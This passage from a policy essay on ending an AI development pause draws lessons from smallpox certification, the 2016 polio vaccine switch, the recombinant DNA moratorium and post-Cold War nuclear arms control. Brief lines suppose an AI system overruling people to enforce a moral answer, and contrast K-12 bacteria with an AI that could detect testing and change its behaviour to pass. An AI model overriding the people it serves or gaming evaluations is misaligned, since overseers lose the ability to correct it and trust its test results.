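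Ordinary research seems unlikely to solve all of these problems within a decade. Some are philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in centuries, and AI companies put very little work into them. A pause would allow more time, but people might not use it well, since most care little about the welfare of wild animals or AI systems. An aligned superintelligence might take these questions more seriously.

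Another option is to stop at AI of about human ability and use it to work on the philosophical questions before going further. If people could eventually answer them, AI systems of similar ability should be able to answer them faster. But nobody knows how to grade answers in philosophy, so developers will find it easier to train AI to do AI research. Such systems would probably be able to build superintelligence before they could work out what it ought to do.

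A correct moral answer would also have to change what people do. Many moral philosophers condemn factory farming, yet it continues. An AI system that had found the right answer could try to convince people, which might take generations, or it could overrule them. Overruling them would correct the moral error by taking away the influence that Kulveit and colleagues want people to keep.

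## Smallpox and polio: eradication certified, and a withdrawal that failed

Nobody has yet tried any of the six proposals for AI, but governments have declared other worldwide dangers over, and in the case of smallpox they were right. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the world free of smallpox, which had killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the campaign's official history by the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues, explains how the Assembly reached that decision. Fenner chaired the commission that certified the result, so this is an insider's account, though it is candid about mistakes.

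The declaration that smallpox was gone had to be convincing, because governments would rely on it in deciding whether to stop vaccinating their populations and stop asking travellers for vaccination certificates. Many officials and scientists had doubted throughout the campaign that eradication was possible. WHO also had an obvious interest in announcing success, so it asked outsiders to judge.

### Two years without a case

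The last person to catch smallpox naturally, in Somalia, developed the rash on 26 October 1977. Before certifying eradication, WHO required at least two years of active searching after the last known case. A group of experts had chosen two years in 1967 without much discussion, and Fenner and colleagues call the number arbitrary. It turned out to be cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found new outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after officials thought the disease had stopped spreading, but the gap didn't come close to two years anywhere. WHO's smallpox staff came to think that one year would be enough where searching had stayed intensive, but they kept to two.

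An earlier definition, from 1962, required three years without a case after the end of a "satisfactory vaccination programme". The later rule dropped the reference to vaccination and depended only on whether the disease was still spreading, so the amount of work a country had done no longer counted.

Less searching for smallpox was acceptable where more time had passed since the last known case. In western Africa, intensive searching had largely stopped two years after that case. But by April 1976, when a commission certified the region, nearly six years had passed, and a hidden epidemic would have had to infect many hundreds of people to last that long.

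Each commission consisted of outside experts who read a country's own report, chose which districts and villages to visit, and judged whether local health workers would have noticed a case. It then either declared itself satisfied or named the specific steps the country still had to take to satisfy it.

The first commission, for South America in 1973, was poor. Its chairman was a senior Brazilian health official, although Brazil was the main country under examination. It looked at the records rather superficially and recommended that routine vaccination continue. WHO did better in Indonesia the next year. It invited members from Australia and Malaysia, two countries that would have been among the first to suffer if Indonesia still had smallpox. Both members arrived extremely doubtful. One had heard rumours of cases in Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly spreading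 in the slums of Jakarta. An Indonesian health official told them to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". WHO's staff welcomed their doubts because other countries would trust a verdict that had persuaded such sceptics.

By the end of 1979, commissions had certified 63 countries, and experts had examined another 16 through visits or detailed reports. All other countries signed statements that they had seen no smallpox for two years. On 9 December 1979, the Global Commission, the group of scientists that Fenner chaired, accepted the last two countries, China and Cambodia, as free of smallpox and certified that the disease was gone worldwide. The Assembly accepted its conclusions unanimously five months later.

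### Why outsiders could check the claim

Smallpox was unusually easy to look for. Nearly everyone who caught it became visibly ill, and the few who didn't did not spread it. The virus did not lie dormant in people who had recovered, and it had no animal host. An American foundation had picked yellow fever for worldwide eradication in 1915, but the goal became hopeless in the 1930s, when researchers discovered that the yellow fever virus also lived in wild animals.

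Smallpox also had to keep spreading to survive. WHO gives the incubation period, the time between infection and illness, as 7 to 17 days. If each case led to the next after about three weeks, smallpox would have needed an unbroken chain of about 35 cases to last two years. Even if health workers had only a 10% chance of noticing each case, they would have had about a 2.5% chance of missing all 35.

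WHO also checked how well the searches worked. Severe smallpox left permanent facial scars on about 70% of survivors, so survey teams looked for scarred children. Some older children should have had scars from the years when smallpox was still common, so supervisors doubted the work of any team that found none. The age of the youngest scarred child gave an independent estimate of when the disease had stopped spreading. In countries that had only the milder form, which rarely left scars, health workers reported chickenpox, because a system that caught most cases of chickenpox would probably have caught smallpox too. In 1978 and 1979, laboratories working with WHO tested almost 9,000 specimens from suspicious rashes and found no smallpox.

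Rewards also helped stop officials from hiding cases, which they sometimes did. In India, a reported case suggested that the local health officer had vaccinated badly, and his superiors might transfer him for it. A cash reward showed that the government wanted to hear about cases, and it gave junior staff a reason to report them to his superiors. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person anywhere who reported a real case that had spread from one person to another, and nobody ever collected it. An AI company that expected to lose its licence for reporting a dangerous model would likewise have a reason to keep quiet.

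All this searching still missed outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, caused by people who deliberately infected others with smallpox to immunize them. WHO did not hear about these outbreaks until 1984. They had ended long before the declaration, so it was still true, but it rested on an incomplete record.

### What the declaration left out

Smallpox counted as eradicated once nobody was falling ill with it through natural spread, even if laboratories still held the virus. Some experts had wanted WHO to require the destruction of every laboratory's stock, but no inspector could search every freezer in the world, so WHO chose a goal that it could verify.

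In the summer of 1978, almost a year after the last natural case, two people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox, and one died. The source was a university laboratory that was experimenting with the virus. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like a case imported from abroad and did not restart the two-year clock. This was reasonable, because the question was whether smallpox still spread naturally. But the danger now came from laboratories rather than villages, and Arita and Breman (1979), in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy*, warned that the virus stocks in at least 12 laboratories "pose a real danger" to eradication.

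WHO identified at least 76 laboratories that held smallpox virus in the mid-1970s and persuaded most of them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Two laboratories now officially hold it, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 WHO's member states decided that these stocks should be destroyed in June 1999, but they later kept them for research. Destroying the stocks would no longer ensure that the virus could not return, because scientists in Canada reported in 2018 that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from manufactured pieces of DNA. Unlike the end of a disease's spread, the loss of the ability to make a virus cannot be certified.

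After smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980, governments stopped routine vaccination, the most expensive safeguard, because it was no longer needed. They kept cheaper safeguards in case the declaration turned out to be wrong. WHO's *Post-eradication* (2016) describes a five-year programme based on 19 recommendations. Only researchers at special risk were still vaccinated. WHO continued to supervise the remaining virus stocks and to look for monkeypox, a related disease that can infect humans, in west and central Africa. It also kept reserves of vaccine and an international register of suspected cases.

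### The polio vaccine switch of 2016

Polio is a viral disease that can cause permanent paralysis, and its virus comes in three types. Until 2016, the usual vaccine in poorer countries was oral drops containing live but weakened virus of each type. Oral vaccine has helped cut polio cases by more than 99.9% since the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) began in 1988. Where few people are immune, however, the weakened virus can in rare cases pass from child to child, regain its strength and start an outbreak. Health officials call this a vaccine-derived virus.

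By 2015 the type 2 part of the oral polio vaccine seemed to do more harm than good. Nobody had found wild type 2 virus since 1999, and in September 2015 a global commission confirmed that it was extinct. But according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*, the type 2 part had caused more than 90% of cases from vaccine-derived virus. 155 countries and territories replaced the oral vaccine with one that contained only types 1 and 3 over two weeks in April 2016. To protect children against type 2, countries were also supposed to give them at least one injection of a vaccine made from killed virus, which cannot start an outbreak.

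At first the switch looked like a triumph. Roland Sutter, then at WHO, announced the good news in *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. For two years, outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus occurred in only four countries. Then they spread:

| Period | Children paralysed by vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to April 2019 | 84 | 7 |
| May 2019 to April 2020 | 544 | 21 |
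| May 2020 to April 2021 | over 1,000 | 24 |
| May 2021 to April 2022 | 758 | 20 |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | 601 | 20 |

*Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), a review that GPEI commissioned in 2023, concluded that "the switch was a failure". A draft that GPEI (2024) released for comment in April had called it an "unqualified failure". The verdict is believable partly because it embarrassed the organization that asked for it and contradicted what Sutter had said earlier.

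In the six years and four months before the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 318 cases of paralysis in 15 countries, or about 50 a year. In the eight years after it, the virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, or more than 400 a year, and GPEI spent over $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

These totals leave out one benefit of the switch. The old oral vaccine directly paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 people a year, and GPEI attributes up to 38% of such cases to type 2. Removing type 2 would have prevented at most about 150 of these cases a year, or 1,200 over eight years. The outbreaks caused about 2,900 more cases than the old rate would have produced in the same time. On these figures the switch did more harm than good, unless the outbreaks would have grown a great deal without it.

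### Which preconditions the programme missed

The programme had set its conditions years before the switch, and early reviews said that countries had largely met them. Molodecky and Sutter checked them again with the benefit of hindsight:

| Condition | Finding |
|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus is extinct | Met |
| The replacement vaccine is licensed and in good supply | Met |
| All countries stop using the old vaccine at about the same time | Met |
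| No persistent outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 virus | Not met |
| Surveillance good enough to find outbreaks | Not met |
| A stockpile of type 2 vaccine for emergencies | Not met (519 million doses, against an original plan of 750 million) |
| The ability to stop outbreaks | Not met |
| At least one dose of killed-virus vaccine in routine use everywhere | Not met (the programme had about half the doses it needed) |
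| Destruction of leftover old vaccine within three months | Not met |

The conditions that the programme met were mostly about carrying out the switch, while most of those it missed were about coping if type 2 virus came back. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who made the decision, because Molodecky and Sutter had to supply a standard where the original plan had none. But everyone knew about the shortage of killed-virus vaccine before the switch, and the programme went ahead anyway.

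The plan's rule about existing outbreaks also had a gap. A persistent outbreak found between March and September 2015 would have delayed the switch by at least a year, but the plan had no provision for one found later. In late April 2016, as countries were changing vaccines, Nigeria reported an outbreak in Borno state. Other outbreaks were spreading undetected. One in Somalia probably began in 2014 but wasn't found until October 2017, and one in the Philippines began in 2014 but wasn't found until 2019.

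Polio can spread unnoticed like this because most people who catch it never become seriously ill. Type 2 virus paralyses only about one in every 2,000 people it infects, so an outbreak that infects 1,000 people has about a 60% chance of paralysing nobody. A search for visible cases, like the one used for smallpox, would miss almost all of these infections. Health workers can also find the virus in sewage, but in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had more than 700 cases after the switch, only 2.5% of sewage samples contained the vaccine-derived virus.

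Molodecky and Sutter blame the failure mainly on the programme's inability to stop the virus from spreading, rather than on the hidden outbreaks. Some virus was bound to turn up after the switch. Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks quickly with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Pakistan had kept its emergency teams in practice because it still had wild type 1 virus, while Nigeria's ability to respond declined after it got rid of wild polio.

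To stop outbreaks, health workers gave children live type 2 vaccine, which could also start new ones. In the eight years after the switch, researchers identified 26 separate vaccine-derived type 2 viruses in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of these, 22 came from type 2 vaccine used inside the country, though the earliest went back to doses given before the switch. Some governments responded late because they waited for a more stable vaccine, which has itself since started at least 15 outbreaks.

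The withdrawal would have been hard to reverse even for a programme that recognized its mistake. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk, partly because of strict new rules for handling the virus. When cases rose more than sixfold in the fourth year, health workers used about the same number of emergency doses as the year before, because the stockpile was running low. Each year's newborns lacked the protection the old vaccine had given, so any new outbreak could spread to more people.

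The programme had also never defined what would count as failure or scheduled a formal review of the outcome. The full evaluation came after eight years. A review after two or three might have led the programme to change course before the outbreaks became established.

### A true declaration and an unsafe withdrawal

The declaration that wild type 2 polio had been eradicated wasn't premature, because the virus was gone in 2015 and none of the later outbreaks came from it. The failure came from withdrawing the vaccine, which had also been protecting children against the weakened virus it put into circulation. So a declaration can be true even when removing a safeguard is unsafe. Whether removal is safe depends on what else the safeguard does, and on whether anyone could cope if removing it turned out to be a mistake.

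Safeguards on AI would often do more than one job too. If researchers proved that a powerful model was aligned, they might want to remove the guards and data centre restrictions that were there to contain a system nobody trusted. But the same measures would also stop thieves from copying the model and retraining it to do harm, so removing them could cause a disaster even if the model really was aligned. Similarly, a government might confirm that no country was secretly training a dangerous system and then dismiss the inspectors, whose presence might have been what kept anyone from trying.

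GPEI still plans to withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine one day. Molodecky and Sutter say it should first eliminate wild polio and every persistent vaccine-derived outbreak, and show that it can end new outbreaks within six months. They say it should keep buying emergency vaccine for more than five years after the withdrawal, restarting the count after each outbreak. They also want critics to draw up an alternative plan, and want failure defined before the withdrawal begins. In 2024 they thought meeting the conditions would take at least five years of maximum effort.

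Much of this would carry over to ending a halt on AI development, but not Molodecky and Sutter's suggestion that the countries with the lowest risk give up the vaccine first so that others can learn from them. A low-risk country that relaxed its controls on AI would attract the developers who most wanted to escape them, and anyone could copy a dangerous model made there to the rest of the world within hours.

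## The recombinant DNA moratorium: how scientists lifted their own ban

In 2016, 155 countries gave up a polio safeguard within two weeks. It took much longer to relax the safeguards on recombinant DNA research. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and lifted most of the ban after seven months. The US government then spent about six years loosening the rules that replaced it.

The halt concerned recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. Typically they cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and splice in a gene from another species. They then put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. The usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which lives in the human gut. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes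 cancer in mice and hamsters. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, other scientists feared that bacteria carrying SV40 genes might settle in somebody's intestine and cause cancer.

### A ban with a way out

In June 1973 scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger, and the Academy formed a committee under Berg. Its letter appeared in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

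- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" (1974) asked only for caution. It acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile research might never happen as a result of its recommendations.

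Unlike MIRI's draft treaty on AI, the letter contained an exit condition. Scientists were to hold back until they had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate methods of stopping the new molecules from spreading. The letter didn't specify who would judge this, but it called for an international meeting early the next year to review the question, so the halt began with a rough date for reconsidering it.

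Many scientists protested the halt, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some biologists had already complained about the drawbacks of caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the period, quotes Francis Black of Yale telling a 1973 meeting that safety precautions would use up grants and delay the control of cancer, so people who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

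### What the scientists knew when they lifted it

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards, although they had not learned that it was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. Scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect animals or people.

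The participants lifted the ban because they thought they could contain whatever they made. They sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk, from minimal to high, with stricter laboratory precautions at each higher level. They called this sorting provisional because an experiment might prove more or less dangerous than they supposed.

Much of their confidence came from the idea, which took hold at the meeting, that researchers could alter bacteria and plasmids so that they hardly multiplied outside the laboratory. This might make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". Many of the riskier experiments required such weakened organisms and had to wait until some were available, which researchers expected in the near future.

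The scientists at Asilomar also kept a ban on copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. So in 1975 they declared only that the danger from most of the work could be contained, and they left the ban in place where they doubted this.

### The rules of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines and issued them in June 1976. Bernard Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an account by an NIH official, describes four levels of physical containment:

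| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital laboratory that grows germs from patients |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | Air that flows only into the laboratory, as if the whole room were a hood |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets, which scientists reach into through gloves fixed to the wall of the cabinet |

The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For the second, researchers altered K-12 so that it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. They had to submit data to the NIH on how well it survived. The third level required still stronger evidence. A 1981 study of genetic engineering by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, found that nobody had yet produced an organism that qualified.

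The NIH could enforce these rules by cutting off an institution's funding. It had no such power over companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, so companies followed the rules voluntarily.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave laypeople a say in the decision. In 1976 its city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions.

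### How the rules came off

The NIH never announced that the danger was over. From December 1978 anybody could propose a change to the rules. An advisory committee discussed the proposals in open meetings, and the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, records the main steps:

- In December 1978 the NIH lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous.
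- In January 1980 it lowered physical containment for some work with K-12, which researchers used in about 80% of experiments, and no longer required many of them to report the details.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.
- In April 1982 it issued a simpler version, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The last step was a compromise. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organize Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory.

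Even before K-12 was exempt, the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels. About 97% no longer needed federal registration or review.

### The evidence for relaxing them

The first important evidence came from experts rather than new experiments. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that E. coli K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Their conclusion mattered more than any estimate of how dangerous the foreign genes were, because most researchers were using K-12.

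The NIH also planned direct tests. Time's *Doomsday* describes a trailer on the NIH grounds in Maryland where scientists were to run "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses. The trailer stood behind a barbed-wire fence and had airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets.

The best-known test came from an NIH team that included Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents but isn't known to harm people. Mice catch it easily and make antibodies against it, so a blood test shows whether they have been infected. The team put the virus's DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into weakened K-12, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The mice did not become infected. When the team cut the viral DNA out of the plasmids and injected it without the bacteria, it could infect mice, so the DNA was still infectious but had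 not passed from the bacteria into the animals.

This was a fair test of the original fear, because polyoma belongs to the same broad group of viruses as SV40 and the researchers gave it every chance to infect the mice. If a complete virus couldn't escape from K-12, a single frog gene was unlikely to be more dangerous. But the test covered only one virus and one strain of bacteria, and the first results appeared in print in March 1979, three months after the NIH had relaxed its rules. The 1974 letter had asked for a wider programme of such tests, but the NIH didn't complete its plan for one until September 1979. The first relaxation therefore seems to have relied mainly on expert judgement about K-12 and on the absence of accidents.

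The safety record became more impressive as the work spread. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms over ten years without any demonstrated hazard. A scientist quoted by the National Academies estimated that 100,000 to a million experiments had been done without "a sniffle".

How much this proves depends on how likely each experiment was to cause harm. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of visibly harming somebody, the chance of 100,000 harmless experiments in a row would be about 1 in 22,000, so the record rules out a risk of that size. But if each had a 1 in a million chance of starting a pandemic, there would still be a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 experiments without one. The record therefore gave people good reason to stop worrying about a frequent, moderate danger, but those who feared a very rare disaster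 had to rely on arguments about why K-12 couldn't cause one.

The record also covers only the experiments that the rules allowed, and reviewers were still catching mistakes. In one application, a researcher proposed to copy DNA from a species without mentioning that the species makes a potent nerve toxin. A member of the advisory committee happened to know the species, and the committee refused the application.

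### What nobody tested

The evidence concerned accidents with K-12 and similar hosts. It had little bearing on the experiments that stayed banned, such as putting genes for certain toxins into bacteria, or on releasing altered organisms into the environment. The rules did not cover other ways of mixing genes between species, such as fusing two cells. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had assessed the risks of cell fusion, and thought that leaving it out of the rules might look inconsistent. Companies began asking permission for large-scale production in 1979, but the advisory committee had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981.

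No one tested what would happen if somebody wanted to do harm, either. Weakening a bacterium for safety does not protect against someone who chooses a stronger one. In June 1982 the committee decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because it thought the international convention of 1972 already did. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that this treaty came into force a month after Asilomar. The committee's reading of the treaty was reasonable, but the treaty had not stopped the Soviet weapons programme that Carlsmith cites.

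### Was it a model, a false alarm or an evasion?

Admirers see a profession that made some sacrifice to stop before anyone was hurt, and resumed only with safeguards. Later scientists have followed the pattern. *Trust in Science* describes how researchers debating CRISPR–Cas9, a tool for editing genes, moved from private discussions to a published call for a ban and then to a large conference.

Other scientists concluded that their colleagues had overreacted to imaginary risks. Several signers of the letter also came to think the early fears were exaggerated, and later evidence about K-12 supports that view. But the 1974 letter covered bacteria and plasmids in general, before researchers had settled on a weak strain as their standard host. If they settled on it partly because of the halt, the good safety record is partly a result of the precautions, so it can't show that they were unnecessary.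 A halt is also useful if it reveals that the danger is small, provided the halt itself doesn't do too much harm.

The restrictions caused modest delays. The Office of Technology Assessment found that two European groups got a head start of about a year on American ones while US rules prohibited copying the hepatitis B virus. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation*, by a group of left-wing scientists, argued that the benefits of the research would be worth as much in 25 years as in 20, and called for five or ten years of slower work. That argument is easier to accept for research with no use in sight than for a vaccine, because people who die waiting for a vaccine don't benefit from it later.

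The same article complained that the people who called the halt were research directors, who had publicly praised only the rewards of the work. They had an interest in keeping the pause short and the question narrow. WHO looked for outsiders who doubted the claim when it certified the end of smallpox, but at Asilomar the scientists largely judged their own work. The members of the Cambridge board had no research to protect and reached much the same conclusion, which partly answers the complaint.

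It does not answer the complaint that the scientists left out ethics. They had thought about it. Berg and about 80 others discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Yet the 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement dealt only with safety, and the director of the NIH later said that its policy did not address possible future changes to the genes of "higher forms of life, including man". *Splicing Life* (1982), a report by the President's Commission, a federal ethics panel, took up that question more than seven years after Asilomar, when the research was already routine.

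The narrow question also made the exit condition usable. Scientists could test whether K-12 survived in the gut, but not whether people should alter human genes. If the halt had depended on agreement about that, it would probably have lasted for decades or, more likely, collapsed. The drawback was that people could easily mistake an answer about safety for an answer to every concern about the research.

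### Why the halt could end

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. Most of them depended on public money, and the leading researchers knew one another, so a letter could halt the research. By the time thousands of laboratories were doing it, the NIH already had rules and local committees. A halt that began in 1982 would have been much harder to keep.

The experiments were also small. Researchers usually lengthened a bacterium's DNA by less than a thousandth, and they needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres. The small scale made containment easier, but it did not limit the possible harm, because a bacterium that could live outside the laboratory would have multiplied on its own.

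The ability to test the hazard in steps helped scientists most. They could use a mouse virus in place of a human one, start in a sealed cabinet, and move to an ordinary bench if nothing went wrong. The NIH relaxed the rules for named organisms, and each new combination of bacterium and plasmid needed its own approval. K-12 stayed essentially the same while scientists studied it, and it couldn't detect that it was being tested and change its behaviour to pass. By contrast, an AI company that resumes training after a pause is usually trying to build a system that nobody has studied.

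## Nuclear danger after the Cold War: a risk period that seemed to end

Fenner's commission certified the end of smallpox, and the NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after debates in open meetings. Nobody certified the end of nuclear danger, but around 1991 many governments, funders and ordinary people began to act as if it were over. They had good reason to, since US-Soviet relations had improved faster than almost anyone expected.

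### How the danger came to seem past

In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to make the later treaties possible. The main steps were:

- Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, nearly 2,700 of them, and inspected each other's work.
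- START I, which they signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under the treaty's counting rules.
- In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons and took bombers and many long-range missiles off alert. Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Neither waited for a treaty.
- START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to 3,500 long-range warheads at most. It never took effect.

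The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by researchers from the first atomic bomb project, publishes the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. In December 1991 it moved the hands from 10 minutes to midnight to 17, the furthest from midnight they had ever been. This was outside the Clock's 15-minute range, which its founders had thought would always be enough. According to the Bulletin's *A new era* (1991), board members disagreed at first but came to share a conviction that the world was changing "in fundamental and positive ways".

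The Bulletin did not claim that seventeen minutes to midnight meant safety, but public attention fell sharply. Perhaps a million people rallied in New York against the nuclear arms race in 1982, and no anti-nuclear rally in the 1990s was on that scale. American military spending dropped by about a third in real terms from its peak in the 1980s. In 1999 the US government closed its separate agency for arms control and moved the work into the State Department. But from 1991 onwards Congress paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, which was probably some of the most useful spending on nuclear safety in that decade.

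### What had not ended

The Bulletin still counted more than 40,000 nuclear weapons worldwide when it moved the Clock forward to 14 minutes to midnight in 1995, according to a copy of its timeline in CNDP's *It Is 2 Minutes to Midnight*. The Bulletin also worried that terrorists might get into badly guarded nuclear sites in the former Soviet Union. Some observers had expected the hands to move back again, but the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that a panel of 12 had told the Bulletin's board that the promise of 1991 "was not borne out".

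Both countries also kept hundreds of missiles ready to launch within minutes. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming them at each other's countries, but crews could re-aim them almost at once.

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Officers alerted President Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he could use to authorize a nuclear attack. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering an attack, and the good relations of the time may have made everyone readier to suspect a mistake. Even so, the alarm came while the Clock still stood at 17 minutes to midnight.

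Less attention also made accidents more likely. In August 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing it, and the Air Force took about 36 hours to notice that the warheads were missing. Investigators partly blamed declining attention to nuclear work since the Cold War.

### The Clock is a judgement

| Year | Setting | Main events behind it |
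|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | First appearance |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1984 | 3 minutes | Breakdown of talks between the superpowers |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, START I |
| 1995 | 14 minutes | Slower disarmament, poorly guarded material |
| 1998 | 9 minutes | Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | North Korean tests, worsening relations between the great powers |
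| 2026 | 85 seconds | Expiring treaties, wars, climate change, AI |

These settings are judgments, not measurements. The magazine's Science and Security Board chooses them after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The artist who made the first setting put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because she liked the balance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Great Leap Backward* (1991). The Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many historians regard as the closest the world has come to nuclear war, because the crisis ended before the board could meet.

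The Clock also now covers more than nuclear war. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons for the latest setting, alongside expiring nuclear treaties. So the move from 17 minutes in 1991 to 85 seconds does not mean that nuclear war is now twelve times as likely. The Clock does record what a group of informed people thought at the time, and their views in 1991 were widely shared.

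### How the treaties ran out

The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia then abandoned START II. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. That left New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers.

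Verification of New START broke down years before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending the data the treaty required. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported.

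Putin had offered to keep the New START limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, who argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He cited China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia replied that Britain and France should then join as well. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts first.

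DiNanno makes a reasonable argument about what the next treaty should cover, but he does not explain why having no limits in the meantime is better. His argument also shows a weakness in any agreement between two leading powers, including one on AI. Even if both comply, they may abandon it when a third country catches up. The AI 2040 plan draws on the same history when it assumes that a deal on AI will eventually break down.

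At the end of September, talks on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin's spokesman said they were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the sentence that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it gives no date and does not commit any of the three countries to reducing anything. Two years after the 1985 declaration, the United States and the Soviet Union had a treaty with inspectors. The new declaration may lead to something similar.

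### South Africa gives up its bombs

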